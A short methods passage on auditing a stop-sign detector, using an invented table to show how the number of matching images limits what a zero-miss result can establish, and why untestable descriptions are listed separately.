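Results belong beside the number of cases that produced them. In this invented example, the detector missed no signs at all:

| Description | Images returned | Images that fit | Signs missed | 95% upper limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a stop sign at night" | 240 | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| "a stop sign partly covered by snow" | 60 | 12 | 0 | 22% |
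| "a stop sign lying on the road" | 60 | 0 | – | Not tested |

The first row is fairly strong evidence about clear night scenes of the kind the matcher returns. The second is compatible with the detector missing one snowy sign in five. The third provides no evidence, and rows like it are common. Johnson and colleagues had to drop 44 of their 180 hypotheses because too few pictures matched. The auditor should list such descriptions separately and say what would make a test possible, which here might be an afternoon spent photographing a stop sign laid on a closed road.
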